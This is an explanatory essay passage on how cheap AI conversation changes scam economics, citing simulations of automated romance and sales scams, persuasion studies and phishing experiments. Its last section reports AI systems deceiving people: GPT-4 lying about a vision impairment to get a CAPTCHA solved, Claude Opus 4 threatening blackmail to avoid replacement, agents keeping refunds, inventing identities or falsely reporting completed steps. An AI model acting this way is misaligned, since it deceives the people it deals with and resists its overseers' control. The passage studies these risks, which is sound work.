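If each conversation costs the scammer $50, the outlandish story turns a loss into a good profit. At $0.50, it earns nearly $10,000 less than the other story, because the five payers it loses are worth far more than the money saved by avoiding 900 conversations. The two stories earn the same at about $11 per conversation.

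So Herley's model predicts that cheaper conversation will make scams more believable and lead scammers to pursue people they would once have ignored. The records that Koorimannil, the trafficked worker in Myanmar, gave to AP contain a hint of this. He used AI-based software to target people in at least 17 countries, including a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a pastry chef in Turkey. A syndicate that had to find a Kyrgyz speaker would probably have left the farmer alone. But the records cover only one man's work, and there are no earlier figures to compare them with.

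Herley's argument is weakest in its evidence about the emails. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he had no data on which emails made money. Perhaps beginners were copying an easy, well-known format that mostly failed, while more believable emails earned more. This is a good objection to his explanation of the Nigerian emails, but it doesn't affect his arithmetic. Human operators in the scam compounds screened their targets strictly, as his model predicts when labour is expensive.

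### When screening still pays

Scammers don't have to choose between pursuing everyone and repelling almost everyone. They can also rank the people who reply from most to least promising and work down the list. Each step down reaches some more of the payers, along with more people who will never pay. In Herley's model, it is worth continuing as long as

share of payers gained / share of non-payers added > (1 − d)/d × C/G

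In the invented example, the right-hand side is about 1.26 at $50 per conversation and 0.012 at $0.50. How many people are worth pursuing at each cost depends on how well the scammer can rank them. Herley's illustration uses a ranking that places a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time. With that ranking, the scammer should pursue about 78% of the payers and 15% of the non-payers at $50, and practically all of the payers and 94% of the non-payers at $0.50.

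This counts only the cost of conversation, and other costs may hardly fall. In romance-baiting, senior staff take over for the extraction stage. If each handover costs $100 of their time, passing on all 1,000 repliers would lose about $60,000, while passing on only 100, including 15 of the payers, would earn about $20,000. The scammer therefore still needs to screen repliers, but no longer needs a ridiculous first message to do it. A language model can chat with everyone for weeks, and the syndicate can then hand over only those who seem ready to invest.

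Defensive bots that pose as victims give scammers another reason to screen. In the model by Satyam and colleagues, a scammer loses one payment by wrongly dropping a real person but may lose a mule account by trusting a bot. Replacing the account costs the same however little the scammer spent on the conversation. But a scammer who delays the request for payment to look for signs of a bot will lose some real victims. This screening protects few people, since its purpose is to find real victims.

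### What a complete scam cost in a simulation

*Cheap Date?* measured what it costs to automate a romance scam from start to finish. Francis, Bright and Gallacher ran 19 models ten times each in an artificial environment with a dating service, a social network and webmail. A run counted as complete if the agent sent an email that asked for a bank transfer and included payment details. This happened in 21 of the 190 runs (11%), all with open-weight models (EconoTimes, *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests*, 2026).

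A completed run cost about $0.20 in model use. The average across all runs was about $0.30, or roughly $2.70 per transfer request when failed runs are counted. A real scammer would soon stop using the models that failed, so the cost per request would be closer to $0.20. These figures exclude the cost of accounts, identity documents and money laundering.

The researchers programmed the simulated targets to comply so that they could see whether an agent could get through every step, but this also made the conversations unusually easy and cheap. A real target may chat for two months, ask for a video call and then lose interest. The $0.20 is therefore a poor estimate of what a successful scam would cost, and the 11% does not measure how many people would pay. The models might also score above 11% if the prompts and tools were adapted to each one, which the researchers did not do.

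*Cheap Date?* estimated a saving of at least 90%. In the invented example, a 90% saving would cut the cost of a conversation to $5. The believable story would then earn $35,000 and the outlandish one $29,500, so the change in strategy doesn't depend on conversation becoming almost free.

Short scams cost even less. Squire's 1,200 conversations about free patio furniture cost at most $18 in total, including the cost of simulating the buyers, or 1.5 cents per conversation and about 2.5 cents per payment. Most successful sales took only three or four turns.

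An earlier paper, *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), had a similar gap. It found that agents could carry out the steps of common phone scams and recover when a victim gave them wrong information, but it did not test whether they could persuade a victim. It noted that in a real scam, the agent would first have to convince the victim that it was legitimate.

### Why closed models stopped here but played personas elsewhere

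In *Cheap Date?*, no closed model (one that people can use only through a developer's service) reached the transfer request. Yet Claude, a closed model, played thousands of personas in the 2026 dating-app network.

The likely explanation is that the two tasks revealed different amounts of the scheme. In the simulation, one agent had to find a target, build a relationship and ask for a bank transfer, so the fraud was visible in its instructions and actions. In the app network, Claude received what looked like ordinary role-play, while other software handled the billing. A safeguard that depends on recognising fraud works much better in the first situation.

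Squire's results partly support this. The buyer paid in 48% of conversations when the seller had recognised a possible scam but kept playing, and in 85% when the seller's readable reasoning showed no sign of recognition. The difference also appeared within a single model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which took an advance payment in 65 of the 105 conversations in which it recognised the scam and in all 11 in which its readable reasoning showed no sign of recognition.

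But 65 out of 105 is still a majority, so showing a model the whole scheme isn't always enough. GPT-6.1 Sol Pro, another closed model, usually took the money too. A delivery fee can look like ordinary business, though, while an email asking a new sweetheart for a bank transfer is much more obviously dishonest. It is therefore encouraging that closed models resisted romance scams, but they were resisting a fairly obvious version of the task.

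### How much a model can change opinions

Cheap conversations are of little use to a scammer unless they persuade people. The largest experiments on persuasion by language models concern political and social opinions, partly because researchers can change those without doing much harm.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people take part in short debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal information about the participant, such as demographic details, and others did not. The topics ranged from ones on which people held weak opinions to ones on which they held strong opinions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. That corresponds to odds of

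0.644 / 0.356 ≈ 1.81

or 81% better than even. The 95% interval is wide, from 26% to 161%.

The debates are decent evidence that a well-informed GPT-4 could out-argue an ordinary person. They don't establish that the personal information made the difference, though many readers took them as proof that models persuade by tailoring arguments to the individual. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* fixed a calculation error in the comparison between GPT-4 with and without that information. After the correction, the information raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with an interval from −3% to +128%, and p rose from 0.04 to 0.07.

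*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) found in an experiment that GPT-4's messages changed people's views, but that messages tailored to a particular reader worked no better than generic ones.

A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), used the same scale to measure several possible influences on persuasion. Its three experiments included 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. For the leading models of early 2025, the final ratings differed by about 10.6 points from those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

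| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message | 3.60 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different later training | 3.50 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.59 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

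The comparisons involve different models and baselines, so the rough size of each effect matters more than the exact ranking. Personal information had by far the smallest effect, which is consistent with the microtargeting experiment.

Some of the claims that made the models persuasive were false. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the training and prompting methods that increased persuasion also made the models less accurate. A scammer has no reason to care about accuracy, and a fake investment expert who answers every objection with three plausible statistics may be more convincing than one who gives a single correct figure.

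The result for model size suggests that persuasiveness won't be limited to the biggest models. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that even a hundredfold increase in training compute would make a model only about 3.2 points more persuasive. Choosing among draft replies made Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a good laptop, about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Size still matters for other parts of a scam, since very small models could not complete the steps in *Cheap Date?*.

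### From an opinion to a payment

A participant gives up nothing by moving ten points on a scale. An average shift of ten points is also little evidence of how many people would act, because it could come from small shifts by many people or large shifts by a few. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* warns against carrying effect sizes from political experiments over to health advice, where people at least still receive arguments and information. In a romance scam, most of the persuasion concerns who is speaking, and statistics about tax policy won't convince someone that an invented suitor is real.

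The tiny effect of personal information in the political experiments may not apply to scams. Those experiments gave the models demographic facts and a participant's existing views. A romance scammer who has written to a widow for two months knows when her husband died and her dog's name. Using such details shows attention, which may matter much more to someone looking for a partner than to someone discussing rail fares. Nobody has measured the effect of such details separately.

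One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion. That is surprisingly durable for a short chat, but a scammer may not need the change to last, because a bank transfer isn't automatically reversed when the victim has second thoughts the following week.

The opinion experiments are therefore good evidence that models can argue well, but they tell us little about how many people would hand over money. Experiments that measure actions, even small ones, are more relevant. The seven-day test by Gressel and colleagues measured whether people installed a free app, but its figures of 46% and 18% come from only 22 people.

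### Phishing emails on real people

A phishing email tries to get someone to click a malicious link or reveal a password. It doesn't require a relationship with the target, so researchers can test it quickly with a harmless link.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested automated spear phishing in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Their software searched the web for information about each of 101 participants, and a language model used it to write a personalized email. The click rate was 54%, the same as for emails written by human experts. Emails that the model wrote and a person then improved reached 56%, while a generic phishing email got 12%.

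The participants were in four groups of about 25, so one person's click changed a group's rate by about four percentage points. The study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points between the model and the experts. The gap between 54% and 12% is too large to be luck, but it reflects both better writing and personal research, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The study is strong evidence that the complete system worked, but weaker evidence that the model was exactly as good as an expert.

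Personal information seems to have mattered more here than in the political debates. An email about a person's own research project gives them a reason to open the link, but knowing their age does little to improve an argument about immigration.

In 2025 Reuters reporters, working with Heiding, asked several popular chatbots to write phishing emails and sent nine of them to 108 senior citizens in California who had volunteered for the test. About 11% clicked. Five of the nine emails got at least one click: two from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude. Nobody clicked on the emails from ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

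The Reuters test shows that ordinary chatbots wrote emails good enough to get clicks, and that someone without much skill could obtain such emails. Reuters did not set out to rank the chatbots, and about a dozen clicks spread over nine emails are too few to do so. The test also had no comparison with emails written by people, so it doesn't show that AI made the older volunteers more vulnerable.

The gap between the 54% and the 11% does not show that older people are harder to fool, because the first experiment used emails based on research into each recipient, while the Reuters emails were much more general. The recruitment and the pretexts also differed. Even 11% would be enormous for a criminal sending millions of emails, but the volunteers had agreed to take part in a study, and the emails did not have to get past the filters that stop most real phishing.

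A click is also only the start of the extraction stage. Neither experiment asked people to enter a real password or send money.

### Lies that nobody wrote

A scripted bot has no aims of its own and sends messages that a programmer wrote, such as the 2005 worm's denial that its file was a virus. A language model agent has a goal and composes its own messages, so it can tell a lie that nobody wrote for it.

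In the best-known case, from early 2023, a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center had GPT-4 try to get a CAPTCHA solved. The center was testing the model for OpenAI before its release. According to the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and that it should make up an excuse. It said it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

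Retellings often exaggerate how independent GPT-4 was. A researcher had pointed it towards TaskRabbit and operated the browser for it. But by OpenAI's account, GPT-4 came up with the excuse itself, and the person it deceived was real. In 2007, spammers probably had people solve CAPTCHAs for their chat bots, whereas GPT-4 itself persuaded the person to help.

Later system cards contain further cases, most of them from tests with invented people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a test in which the model, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, read that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Although nobody had suggested blackmail, the model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement, using pressure rather than deception. In one version it did so 84% of the time, but the researchers had deliberately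 left it few other options, so the percentage doesn't show how often it would do this in ordinary use.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports a milder problem. When instructed to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly in a simulation with several agents, the model was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the other participants. In an example from Andon Labs, a company that tests models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business, the model promised a refund to a customer who asked for one, but then decided to keep the money. It had been told to maximise its bank balance and had no instructions about refunds.

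When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it estimated that 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses in real use were deceptive, down from 4.8% for o3. A typical example is a false report of having completed a step. This differs from a scam in that the deception isn't aimed at getting the user's money or data.

Squire's furniture sellers are closer to social engineering. Their instructions included payment details but no name or phone number, and some of them invented identities to give the guarded buyer. Kimi K3 introduced itself as Dave Rutledge. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash described its phone number in its reasoning as "fabricated but consistent", and the buyer paid in all eight conversations where it gave a number.

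The sellers may have treated this partly as fiction. All 33 phone numbers they invented were in the 555 range, which American films use because the numbers don't reach anyone, and DeepSeek wrote in one conversation that it was role-playing. A real buyer who called the number would have found out at once that it was fake. But the simulated buyers couldn't call, and many real buyers probably wouldn't bother over $70.

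These cases differ in seriousness, but in several of them someone set a goal and the model found a dishonest way to reach it. A scammer therefore no longer has to anticipate every doubt a victim might have. A business that doesn't intend to deceive anyone could also end up with a dishonest sales agent if it rewards sales and doesn't check how the agent makes them.

Models can also be more honest than they are instructed to be. In 44 of Squire's conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 openly declined to follow the script and instead wrote the buyer what it called an "honest" reply.
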